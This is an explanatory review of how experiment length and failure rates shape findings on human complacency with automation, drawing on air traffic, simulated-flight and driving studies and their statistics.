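# Session length and long-term exposure in studies of automation reliance

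## Why the length of an automation experiment matters

Automation reliance means letting a machine do a task, or accepting its output, with less checking than one would otherwise do, or none. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, measure it among pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators and drivers, and more recently among people who take advice from AI systems or give them programming work. Most of their experiments last under an hour, but outside the laboratory people come to rely on a system over weeks and months in which it nearly always works. Whether a short experiment can represent this long-term reliance depends on how behaviour changes with use and how often the system goes wrong.

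### The terms, on one commute

Suppose a commuter's new car steers and controls its own speed on the motorway, but she must still watch the road. Engineers call this partial driving automation, or Level 2 on the scale of the standards body SAE International. On the first morning, she keeps her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the lane markings. By the sixth week, she is reading messages and glancing up now and then. An observer can measure this reliance on the car, for instance by counting the seconds her eyes are off the road.

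Trust is her attitude: the belief that the car will do what she needs when she can't be certain of it. Researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. It need not move in step with reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice, and in the one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors, trust ratings fell further than reliance did. (Comparing a drop on a rating scale with a drop in behaviour takes some faith, but the two clearly are not the same quantity.)

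Suppose a car follows a badly painted line towards a barrier while its display still shows the system as active and no alarm sounds. This is an automation failure, in which the automation does the wrong thing, or nothing, without warning. If the car instead sounded a chime and told the driver to take over, the driver would have met a system limit, which is a situation that the automation cannot handle and announces. A driver who has met only announced limits may learn to wait for the chime before taking over.

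If a driver was reading a message and saw a barrier late, we might call her complacent. Complacency here means checking less than some stated standard requires, so that failures are noticed late or not at all. Without a standard, "complacent" would mean only that she missed something. The standard is easy to state for Level 2 driving automation, because the driver must watch all the time. It is much harder to state for a controller who has six displays and can't watch them all at once.

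Calibration is the match between a driver's trust or reliance and the car's real reliability. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, adopts a strict definition from earlier work, in which trust exactly reflects what the system can do. A driver can trust a system too little or too much, and one who never lets a good system steer is as badly calibrated as one who sleeps while a poor one steers. The car doesn't display its real reliability, so a driver has to infer it from the drives she has had.

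A driver's checking changes in two ways over time, and short experiments conflate them. Within a session, meaning one continuous period of use, she gets worse at noticing rare events as the minutes pass. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. (*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a chatbot session as an uninterrupted period of conversation.) A break gives her a chance to recover. Change across sessions persists after the break, so she begins this Monday's drive checking less than she began last Monday's, although she is equally fresh on both.

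Suppose an experimenter runs one 45-minute session, puts a failure at minute 40, and finds that people miss it more often than a failure at minute 5. By minute 40, they have been watching for longer and have also seen more error-free use, and either could explain the result. To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs people to rest, return for a later session, and encounter a failure early in it.

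### Why experiments are short

Researchers generally agree that longer studies would be useful. Mbelekani and Bengler (2023), in *Systemizing Long-Term Research*, attribute their scarcity to expense and difficulty, including the difficulty of deciding how long is long enough. A laboratory has to pay participants, reserve a simulator and its staff, and persuade the same people to return. Even a single session can only be so long, because tired or bored participants give worse data.

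In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), thirty people, most of them postgraduate students, played a game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. A software agent could aim the gun for them, and they could override its aim at any time. Each person played three 90-second rounds with each of five agents. One agent was flawless, and the other four differed in how accurate they were and in whether their errors followed a pattern. The researchers chose that round length so that people could get used to each agent while the whole experiment fitted within an hour, for which they gave participants a £10 voucher.

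So each agent got four and a half minutes, which was long enough for people to treat the agents very differently. People moved the crosshair for about 25 seconds of each round when playing alone, 24 and 28 seconds with the two inaccurate agents, and one second with the flawless agent. Of the two accurate but imperfect agents, people spent less time correcting the one with a consistent, and therefore predictable, bias (5 seconds a round) than the erratic one (11 seconds).

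The study therefore gives good evidence that people tell agents apart quickly, but none about how much they would eventually rely on each one. Daronnat and colleagues write that the one-hour limit restricted both the number of agents and the time spent with each, and that more time might have improved calibration, or might have led to complacency or outright distrust.

The game produced frequent automation errors, an advantage that most research on automation lacks. The researchers tuned the imperfect agents to hit roughly 70 or 30 per cent of targets when playing alone. About 157 missiles appeared over three rounds lasting four and a half minutes in total, so even the better of these agents would have missed about 47, a higher failure rate than that of any car on sale.

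### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a system fails on average once in 1,000 hours, and failures occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1000). For a 45-minute session (t = 0.75), the chance is about 0.075 per cent, or one session in 1,333.

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the experimenter needs e^(−t/1000) to fall to 0.05, which takes just under 3,000 hours, or 4,000 sessions. One failure would still be too little data. Giving thirty participants an average of one natural failure each would take about 30,000 hours, or 40,000 sessions, and the failures would not be spread evenly among them.

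Real failures don't occur at a constant rate. A car's automation may fail every morning on the same stretch of road with faded markings, and a software update may change the failure rate overnight. But no plausible correction for this would make a 45-minute session long enough.

Experimenters therefore raise the failure rate. One failure in every 45-minute session is 1,333 times the rate in the example, and some designs include several. This changes what participants learn. Someone who sees three failures in half an hour learns, correctly, that this system needs watching, and her checking may be well calibrated to the laboratory version. A commuter who uses the real system for 250 hours a year learns something different, because she has a 78 per cent chance of getting through the year without a single failure.

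A more careful design holds the failure back until the end, so that participants first use the system without errors. This helps, but a short session still gives them little evidence that the system is reliable. After n hours without a failure, a person can rule out (with 95 per cent confidence) only failure rates above about 3/n per hour. A participant who has seen no failures in 45 minutes can therefore rule out only rates above about four an hour. The commuter, with 250 failure-free hours, has over 300 times as much evidence and can rule out anything worse than about one failure in 83 hours.

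People don't compute confidence limits, and they may come to trust automation much faster than the evidence warrants. The players who left the flawless agent alone for 89 seconds out of 90 seem to have done so, though they had nothing at stake in the game. If reliance generally forms that fast, short experiments miss less than the arithmetic implies. Only studies that follow people for longer can show how generally this is true.

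Researchers can also tell participants how reliable the automation is, instead of having them learn it over a long experiment. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) used simulated air traffic control with just one failure, and examined the effect of the reliability people expected, as opposed to what they had experienced. This approach keeps the failure rare without adding much time, but it doesn't establish whether an expectation affects people the way a year of uneventful drives does.

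A short session is most likely to miss naturally occurring failures in areas such as driving, flying and process control, where failures are rare and far apart. This is much less of a problem for AI advice. If an assistant gets one answer in twenty wrong, a session of forty questions has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one error, even if the experimenter plants none. For such systems, the main weakness of a short study is that it does not cover weeks of use.

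### Kinds of study

A single-session study tests each person once. A multi-session study brings the same people back for several controlled sessions over days or weeks, and the experimenter decides what the automation does in each. In a field trial, people use a real system in their daily lives while instruments record what they do. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial of this kind. Usage records are logs that a product keeps regardless of any study, such as every approval a programmer has given a coding agent.

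A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly to trace change within each of them. A study that runs for a year isn't longitudinal if it asks its questions only at the end. In *Longitudinal Studies in HCI Research*, Kjærup, Skov and colleagues (2021) found no agreed definition of the term in research on human-computer interaction. They set a minimum of two measurements of the same variable in each person, and note that some methodologists insist on three. A third measurement is useful because two can show that trust rose, but not whether it is still rising.

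Longer studies also have problems. Mitchell and colleagues, writing about chatbots, note that people drop out of controlled trials that run for weeks, and that participants may behave differently because they know someone is logging them. Usage logs avoid the artificial setting, but the companies that run the products hold most of the data, and a log without random assignment does not show what caused a change. For example, a driver who checks less in month six may have learned to trust the car, or she may have changed jobs and now drive an emptier road.

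### What the reviews counted

*Where We Come from and Where We Are Going* (Frison, Forster and colleagues, 2020) provides the fullest count for driving. It covers 161 empirical papers on driving automation at Level 2 and above, published between 2010 and 2018 in three journals and at three conferences. Of these, 152 (94 per cent) used a single session. The text gives nine as the number that used more than one session, but the breakdown includes only eight: five over a short period, such as up to a week, and three "long-term". The count of three may be too high, because the example given is a survey of Tesla owners that, according to a later passage in the review, compared different drivers at one time and did not follow anyone.

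Frison and colleagues describe the single-session results as snapshots of first-time use. They think one session can be enough to judge whether a display is usable, but expect trust and acceptance to take longer to stabilize. They also doubt that events in simulator studies occur at the same rate as on the road, and in 2020 they knew of no valid figure for how often a driver has to take over from the automation. Raised failure rates are therefore a worse problem than my example suggests, because an experimenter who wanted to use the true rate could not have looked it up.

 

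According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most studies of AI-assisted decisions also test an intervention within one session and measure accuracy, reliance and calibration immediately afterwards, so it is unknown whether the effects persist.

### How long is "long-term"?

Researchers who study people for more than one session don't agree on what counts as long-term. *SPHERE* (2025), a scheme for describing evaluations of human-AI systems, counts anything from days to years. Mbelekani and Bengler cite a definition that starts at six months, but they also cite "longitudinal" studies of adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car in front) that lasted two weeks to two months. Among the 106 self-described longitudinal papers that Kjærup and colleagues examined, 16 lasted two weeks or less, 25 lasted a year or more,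 and 22 gave no duration. Only a little over half discussed change or stability, which longitudinal studies are meant to examine.

*Long-term is no term* (2025), a review by Nkusi and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, examines the loose and sometimes misleading use of "long-term" in research on drivers and vehicles. It also proposes a model of how drivers adapt with repeated exposure, in which the events a driver encounters matter more than duration alone.

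Calendar time is a poor measure of exposure. Mbelekani and Bengler describe a scheme that divides adaptation into five phases. These range from a first encounter of one to six hours, through three or four weeks of learning and up to six months of building trust, to a readjustment after one to two years. The two authors also report the objection that these durations partly reflect how long people had the car rather than how long they used the automation. Someone who uses the system for 20 minutes each working day has used it for under seven hours after four weeks, about as long as nine 45-minute laboratory sessions. If the system failed on average once in 1,000 hours, a hundred such drivers would together have a roughly even chance of encountering at least one failure in those four weeks.

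Researchers also cannot correct a short study by assuming that early effects always fade. *Long-term effects of advanced driver assistance systems* (Larsson and Varhelyi, 2012) found some signs of fading for systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit, whose effects began large and settled at a lower level. But in one study, drivers used adaptive cruise control more at nine months than at two or three. Some drivers with forward collision warnings sped more after longer use, and it was unclear whether this lasted beyond 15 months. Only studies of the speed-limit systems lasted as long as three years.

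## A two-hour air traffic monitoring experiment with two failures

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning software that would warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft might come too close. Controllers would direct less traffic themselves and spend more time watching a computer do it. The planners admitted that the software would miss some problems, and they expected the controller to catch them. Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, researchers at the FAA's medical institute in Oklahoma City, wanted to know whether someone in that position would keep looking for those problems.

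Thackray and Touchstone had tried to find out once before. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (1982), sixteen experienced controllers watched a simulated radar screen for two hours and reported aircraft whose altitude strayed outside set limits. Half of them then corrected the altitude themselves, while the other half left that to the computer and had to step in only if it failed. Those with the computer were somewhat slower to notice the changes, but the difference could have been due to chance. The computer never failed, so the experiment couldn't show how well anyone would have noticed a failure.

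The next study, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), included failures. It tested forty students with no air traffic training, again for two hours. The screen showed sixteen aircraft, eight on each of two flight paths that did not cross, with text beside each aircraft giving its altitude and speed. Students watched for two kinds of event. In one, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to spot. In the other, two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which students could discover only by comparing the numbers. Unreported events disappeared after 90 seconds. There were 36 events, 24 of them same-altitude pairs, and never more than one at a time.

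Half of the students had an aid that displayed a message whenever it detected a same-altitude pair. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one about 15 minutes into the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. Both missed pairs were on course to collide. The other twenty students monitored the same traffic without an aid.

The unaided group makes it possible to separate the effect of the aid from the vigilance decrement. Thackray and Touchstone's *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload* (1988) found that 48 students working without an aid missed 4 per cent of same-altitude pairs in the first hour and 13 per cent in the second. Both groups in the 1989 experiment watched for equally long, so time on task would not explain a difference between them.

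The two researchers predicted such a gap. They expected students with the aid to depend on it more and more and to put less effort into searching. Aided students would then take longer than unaided students to find the pairs that the aid missed, and would overlook more of them. The difference would be bigger at the end of the session than at the beginning.

### What happened at the two failures

| | First failure: found by | Mean time to find it | Second failure: found by | Mean time to find it |
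|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 20 of 20 | 28.2 s | 15 of 20 | 26.0 s |
| Without the aid | 20 of 20 | 14.1 s | 16 of 20 | 23.9 s |

Aided students found 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed, and unaided students found 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone therefore rejected their hypothesis and reported finding no evidence that the aid reduced alertness or "detection efficiency".

That is only part of the result, because they had defined detection efficiency at the start as both detection times and miss rates. The aided students took twice as long as the unaided students to detect the first failure, a statistically significant difference. Detecting a failure late also counts as complacency, and if the unaided group sets the standard, the aided group fell short of it at the first failure.

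Fourteen seconds is a long time in this setting. In the 1988 version of the task every aircraft flew at 450 knots, and two aircraft flying head-on at that speed close by about 3.5 nautical miles in 14 seconds. (A more recent simulation of the same job counts anything under 5 nautical miles as a loss of separation.)

The size of the delay is uncertain, though, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 5 to 23 seconds based on the variances in the report. A few aided students took very long, so the average overstates the delay for a typical aided student. The unaided students may also have been a little lucky, since they averaged 19.8 seconds over all the same-altitude pairs in the first hour.

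It is also unclear whether the aided students were slow because they had learned to trust the aid. The first failure was the sixth or seventh event of the session, so the aid had given at most six alerts by then, apart from any during practice. If this was reliance, it formed within minutes, much as it did among the missile game players who let a flawless agent aim for them. Another possibility is that the aided students lacked practice, because they had been shown where to look each time, while the unaided students had already found several pairs by comparing altitudes.

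The aided students noticed the three Xs as quickly as the unaided students did, and neither group slowed down at this over the two hours, so the aided students were not simply looking away. But someone can scan a screen without comparing the numbers on it. In 1988 Thackray and Touchstone filmed their students' faces. In 39 of the 40 misses they could score, the student was looking at the display throughout, so measuring only where people looked would not have revealed the problem.

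### Why the gap closed

By the second failure, the difference between the groups had shrunk to about two seconds, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. It shrank because the unaided students had become slower, while the aided students had barely changed.

The late averages also make both groups look better than they were. Thackray and Touchstone don't say how they treated misses when averaging, but they must have left them out. Counting five misses at 90 seconds each would push the aided group's variance above 1,000, and the reported figure is 272. Counting every miss as 90 seconds raises the late averages to 42 seconds with the aid and 37 without. So aided students did get worse over the session, as unaided students did, and the gap of five seconds is still well below the original fourteen.

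This counts against the idea that dependence on the aid grows steadily over two hours. It is weaker evidence about what happens when an aid works perfectly for two hours, because all twenty aided students noticed the aid miss a pair after about 15 minutes. For the remaining hour and a half, including during the second failure, they knew it could make mistakes. No group experienced its first failure late in the session.

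The delay at the first failure also has to be weighed against the aid's benefit on the 22 pairs it caught. Aided students located these in 6.6 seconds on average and did not slow down over the session, while unaided students needed 19.8 seconds in the first hour and 30.4 in the second. In the 1988 experiment, the average student missed two of the 24 pairs. Aided students who acted on every alert would have missed an average of only 0.25 pairs, all from the aid's two failures. Even if the aid made people complacent, they were much better off with it in this task.

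### How little two failures per person can show

The detection rates of 87.5 per cent with the aid and 90 per cent without look nearly identical, but they come from only 40 failures in each group. If one treats these as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.875 × 0.125 / 40 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 40) ≈ 0.071

and the 95 per cent interval is −0.025 ± 1.96 × 0.071, which runs from −0.163 to +0.113. In other words, the aid might have made people 16 percentage points worse at finding the pairs it missed, or 11 points better. A fall of 16 points would mean that people missed about a quarter of the aid's failures instead of a tenth, which nobody running an air traffic system would call "essentially the same".

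Even this interval is too narrow for the question the researchers asked. Everyone in both groups found the early failures, so those failures don't show which group was more likely to miss one. The prediction was mainly about the end of the session, where the comparison is 15 of 20 against 16 of 20. The same calculation for the late failures alone gives an interval from 31 points worse to 21 points better.

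If the aid really lowered detection from 90 to 80 per cent, an experiment with 40 failures per group would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Raising that to four times in five would take nearly 200 failures per group, or about 100 people per group with two failures each.

The alternative is to give each person more failures. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran three half-hour air traffic scenarios with 204 students, and the automation failed on six of the 30 conflicts. Half of the students had automation that resolved conflicts, and half had a simpler kind that only highlighted aircraft to check, so each group faced 612 failures in total. At detection rates like those of 1989, and again treating failures as independent, the interval would be about 3.5 percentage points either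 side. The researchers could also track changes within each person, and they found that students resolved fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when they were more tired than they usually were.

But this automation failed four times an hour and on one conflict in five, whereas Thackray and Touchstone's aid in 1989 failed once an hour and on one conflict in twelve. Their aid was more realistic in this respect, although it still failed far more often than any controller would accept. Because it failed so rarely, the experiment was too small to detect anything except a large effect on misses. Small groups remain common in this field. Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026), in *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, reviewed 34 studies, most of which had between 10 and 30 participants.

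### Exposure and realism

Thackray and Touchstone suspected that their instructions had kept the aided students alert. They had told these students that the aid would probably miss a few pairs and that finding them was an important part of the job. In the researchers' experience, students took such tasks seriously and often seemed to think of themselves as real controllers. The questionnaire results were consistent with this explanation. On a nine-point scale, boredom rose from 3.1 to 6.1 over the session and attentiveness fell from 6.8 to 5.2, but the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure or on how much effort they thought the task took.

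A warning like this is realistic, since controllers would get one too, but the experiment can't reproduce how long ago a controller might have heard it. The students had heard it less than about two and a half hours before the second failure, and had since seen that it was true. A controller might have heard it in a training course a year earlier and never seen the software miss anything.

The researchers concluded that complacency might not be a serious problem when people monitor with a computer's help for "relatively short periods of time", but said that their results could not settle what would happen with future systems that almost never fail. They thought that answering this question might require long field studies that introduced occasional failures into real work or a very realistic simulation of it. An aviation authority would probably not allow such failures in real work with passengers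 on board. The researchers hoped that these studies would become possible once prototypes of the new software existed.

It would have been easier to bring the aided students back for a second and third day, with an aid that made its first mistake early on the third day. Researchers had already run monitoring tasks over several days. In their 1988 report, Thackray and Touchstone cite a 1962 experiment in which J. A. Adams and colleagues had people watch an air traffic display for three hours a day on consecutive days.

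It is also unclear how far students can stand in for controllers. In the 1982 experiment, controllers noticed altitude changes faster than students had in an earlier study and missed fewer of them, although they too slowed down after about 90 minutes. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that training might protect controllers from complacency, but a later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid for detecting conflicts. It improved their performance when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

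The students in 1989 also had only one screen to watch and one event at a time to deal with, whereas *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

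## Complacency within half-hour sessions of simulated flight

Unlike Thackray and Touchstone's students, a pilot has to fly the aircraft while monitoring its engines. In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America in Washington, with funding from the US Navy and NASA, ran two experiments on how well people monitor automated engine gauges. Participants also had to fly the simulated aircraft in the first experiment, but not in the second. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports both experiments. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the first in more detail.

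### Three tasks at once

Twenty-four non-pilot adults sat at a monitor with three windows. In one, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In another, they kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. The third showed four engine gauges, whose pointers wobbled constantly around the middle of the scale.

Only gauge monitoring was automated. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer began to wobble around an off-center point, indicating an engine fault. The automation usually detected the fault, turned on a red light, and fixed the problem within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the stray pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds, the pointer returned to normal and the fault counted as missed.

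Each person completed four 30-minute sessions, which the researchers divided into ten-minute blocks with 16 faults each. In the constant-reliability group, the automation caught 14 faults in every block for half of the participants and nine in every block for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, the automation switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

Everyone first practised all three tasks by hand. The researchers then told them that the computer would take over the gauges, so they should concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. The researchers also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

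Parasuraman and his co-workers expected the constant group to do worse. They borrowed an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter strengthens this view. Automation that kept changing would make people less likely to settle on a fixed view.

### The gap between the groups

The two groups did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. The variable group was catching more than 80 per cent of failures after the first 40 minutes, while the constant group's rate stayed low. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues describe detection as substantially worse under constant reliability after about 20 minutes.

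The groups had been about equally good at spotting faults by hand, so the constant group didn't simply contain worse observers. They also responded equally fast when they noticed a failure, and performed about equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks.

Tiredness within a session can't explain the gap either, because both groups had worked for the same length of time. The groups still differed in the fourth, seventh and tenth blocks, each of which opened a new session, when people were relatively fresh. A break did not remove whatever the constant group had picked up in the first session. This is good evidence that people were learning something about the automation, or at least forming a habit in response to it.

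It is less clear what the participants learned. If people relax because automation is reliable, those whose automation missed only two of 16 faults should have relaxed more than those whose automation missed seven. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, which they called somewhat surprising. At face value, the result suggests that the automation's consistency mattered more than how many faults it caught. But each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

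For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, leaving people to find all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant group, who had got used to a steady level of help, improved but never caught up with the variable group.

A short spell of manual work seems to undo some of this complacency. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) describes a follow-up by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy in which the automation caught 87.5 per cent of faults throughout. After 40 minutes, some participants got a 30-second warning, took over the gauges for ten minutes, and then handed them back. They detected automation failures as well as the other participants before taking over, and better afterwards. This suggests that time on task is not the whole problem, because ten more minutes of demanding work would otherwise not have helped.

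The same review mentions an experiment in which pilots showed a similar weakness, so experience in real cockpits doesn't seem to protect people from it, at least in this simulation.

### Twelve failures an hour

Two failures every ten minutes is 12 an hour, and seven every ten minutes is 42. Even the more reliable automation failed 20 times in the 100 minutes before the researchers switched it off. The commuter in the earlier example, whose automation fails once per 1,000 hours, would have to drive for 80 years to experience 20 failures.

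The percentages make it easy to overlook that the number of failures also depended on how often faults occurred. Automation that was "87.5 per cent reliable" handled seven faults in eight, and the simulated engine developed 96 faults an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance if reliability were between 99 and 100 per cent. With this engine, 99 per cent reliability would mean roughly one failure an hour, the same rate as in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment. To fail only once in 1,000 hours, the automation could miss no more than one fault in 96,000.

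People may not have noticed how often the automation failed. When someone missed a stray pointer, it returned to the middle after ten seconds, the green light stayed on throughout, and nothing bad happened. A person who caught half of 12 failures an hour would have known about only six. If she looked less often, she would have seen even fewer and had less reason to look. This could help explain why people with the much worse automation did not become noticeably more careful, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

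Real automation failures often become apparent eventually through their consequences. The simulation hid the consequences of unnoticed failures and made failures more frequent than they are in reality. These two differences may affect people's behaviour in opposite ways.

### The same gauges with nothing else to do

In the second experiment, 16 people watched the gauges without having to steer or manage fuel. They caught the automation's failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or variable.

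The obvious explanation is that complacency depends on competing tasks. Someone who only has to watch the gauges gains little by neglecting them, but someone who is also steering has to take her eyes and mind off the joystick for each check. She is likely to neglect a system that seems to work well without her. This would also explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little complacency in two hours, even though their aid failed much less often.

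Under this explanation, people in the constant group shifted attention from the gauges to the other two tasks, so they should have done better at those tasks than the variable group, but they didn't. The measures of steering and fuel may have been too crude to show a small gain, or people may have used the spare attention to relax a little. The second experiment shows that the competing tasks mattered, but not that people divided their attention efficiently among the tasks.

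People did well when they only had to watch the gauges, even though that is the more monotonous job and monotony is what usually wears down vigilance. This result also limits what one can conclude about time on task.

### A single failure

Robert Molloy and Parasuraman then reduced the number of failures to one in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). The automation failed in either the first or the last ten minutes of a 30-minute session. One group did all three tasks, another only watched the gauges, and a third did a simple, traditional vigilance task, watching a screen for a rare signal.

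More people doing all three tasks noticed the failure when it came early than when it came late. They were also worse at noticing it than at noticing engine faults without automation. So about twenty minutes of flawless operation was enough to cause complacency, without a series of failures that people learn to ignore.

Either time on task or error-free use could explain the decline, as with the failure at minute 40 in the earlier example. The group with the simple vigilance task was also worse at noticing a late signal than an early one, which suggests that time on task can cause a decline without trust in automation. But people who only watched the gauges noticed late failures about as well as early ones, even though they had spent as long on the task and seen the same error-free run. So neither time nor error-free use seems to be enough on its own to produce the decline with these gauges,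 and people had to be doing the other tasks too.

The researchers recorded only one hit or miss per person for each failure, so they were likely to detect only a large effect. This makes the decline among people doing all three tasks more convincing. The finding of no decline among those who only watched the gauges is weaker evidence, because a small decline could have gone undetected.

To separate the effects of learning from those of tiredness, a study has to bring participants back for more than one session. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The second of their two experiments tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions, as Bailey (2004) explains in the dissertation behind the paper, *The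 Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*.

People became worse at monitoring highly reliable automation as they gained experience with it. They gained that experience across sessions with breaks in between, so the vigilance decrement is a less likely explanation than it would be for a decline within half an hour. The result is consistent with people learning from uneventful use that they can check less. They may also have become bored with the experiment by the third session, and a break does not necessarily relieve that boredom.

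People monitored the more demanding displays much worse, and Bailey reports that their performance on these kept falling with experience. This slightly extends the competing-tasks explanation. Monitoring may depend on the total effort that checking requires, whether that effort comes from other tasks or from the difficulty of the check itself.

Bailey and Scerbo also found that the more reliable the automation was, the more people trusted it and the worse they monitored it. That alone doesn't show that trust caused the poor monitoring, since reliability could have affected both separately. But Bailey found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were poorer monitors overall. This fits the idea that trust leads people to check less, although people who dislike checking may also come to say that they trust machines.

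Among experiments with this kind of task, Bailey and Scerbo's second is the closest to ordinary use, because failures were very rare and participants returned for further sessions. But its three sessions amount to only hours of use, while a pilot may fly with the same system for years.

### Thirty or sixty minutes of training

Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, studied exposure more directly by varying how long people trained with the automation. Their 120 participants, aged 19 to 22, used a revised version of the same simulation at Banaras Hindu University in India. After ten minutes of manual practice, half trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60. Everyone then did two 30-minute test sessions. The automation caught 25, 50 or 87.5 per cent of faults, and this rate stayed constant for each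 participant.

Longer training made no visible difference to complacency, though the researchers had expected it to make people less complacent. People with 60 minutes of training caught 48.6 per cent of the automation's failures in the test, and people with 30 minutes caught 49.3 per cent.

Individuals varied enormously, with standard deviations of 37 and 35 percentage points. With 60 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about

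√(37² / 60 + 35² / 60) ≈ 6.6

so the 95 per cent interval extends roughly 13 points either side of the observed difference. Longer training could have made people 12 points better or nearly 14 points worse, and this experiment would not have shown it reliably.

Exposure might still have a real effect that did not show up here. In the 1993 experiments, the gap between the groups appeared within about 20 minutes. If people settle into a way of using the automation that quickly, both groups had done so before the test began, and the comparison came too late to detect it. Longer training may also have made people better at reading the gauges but more inclined to leave them to the computer, so that the two effects cancelled out.

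The automation also failed during the additional half-hour. If faults were as frequent as in the earlier experiments, even the best automation failed six more times. The comparison is between less and more experience of automation that fails every few minutes, so it can't show the effect of half an hour of flawless use, or of longer use, such as a year.

The results by reliability are more informative. The second column below is based on 16 faults every ten minutes, as before, and the last column adds the faults people caught to those the automation caught.

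| Faults the automation caught | Failures per 10 minutes | Failures people caught | Faults caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 59% | 69% |
| 50% | 8 | 46% | 73% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 42% | 93% |

Singh and colleagues found that people caught a significantly smaller share of failures when the automation was more reliable. Most of the drop came between 25 and 50 per cent reliability. Between 50 and 87.5 per cent, which is close to the range that Parasuraman's group had used, detection fell by only about three percentage points. This makes it less surprising that Parasuraman's group found no difference between constant automation of high and low reliability.

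As in the air traffic experiment, people and automation together did best when the automation was most reliable, despite the complacency. The complacency would do harm only if that automation suddenly stopped working and people continued to catch 42 per cent of faults.

Detection also changed slightly over the test. It averaged 50.6 per cent in the first session and 47.2 per cent in the second. Within the half-hour sessions, it rose from 47.7 per cent in the first ten minutes to 54.8 in the second ten, then fell to 44.3 in the last ten. The fall looks like a vigilance decrement, but the earlier rise may just be people warming up. Singh and colleagues say that high reliability impaired monitoring across sessions and blocks, which would suggest some learning as well. In the overall averages, however, detection changed more within sessions than between them.

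All participants in the experiment used automation of constant reliability, so it could not have shown that constant reliability is worse than variable reliability, although the paper's discussion also says it did. Parasuraman's first experiment does support that claim, as does later work in which Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman varied the amount of manual practice. In that later work, too, 60 minutes of practice left people as complacent as 30 minutes, and constant reliability produced more complacency than variable reliability.

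### How often should one look?

All of these experiments count missed failures. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that misses do not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch has to divide her attention, and she will miss some events even if she divides it as well as possible. To call her complacent, one has to show that she looked less often than she should have, which requires a standard for how often she should look.

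Each fault on the gauges lasted ten seconds. Suppose a person glances at the gauges every T seconds and always recognizes a fault when she sees one. If T is ten or less, she catches every fault. If T is longer, she catches a share equal to 10/T, so glancing every 20 seconds catches half of the faults and glancing every 24 seconds catches about 42 per cent. A person who misses more than half of the faults may therefore still be checking the gauges more than twice a minute while also steering and managing fuel.

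Whether a participant checks the automation too seldom depends on how much she loses by each glance. With two failures every ten minutes, a glance has about a one in 30 chance of finding a new failure if her last glance was at least ten seconds earlier. She should therefore look every ten seconds if catching a failure is worth more than 30 times what she loses by a glance, and not at all if it is worth less. The threshold is about nine times that loss with seven failures every ten minutes, and 360,000 times with one failure in 1,000 hours.

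Parasuraman's participants could not make this calculation, because the researchers did not tell them how much a missed fault mattered compared with a wandering target or a low fuel tank. The researchers asked them to concentrate on the other two tasks and also to catch every failure. A participant who gave the first instruction more weight would have looked complacent in the results.

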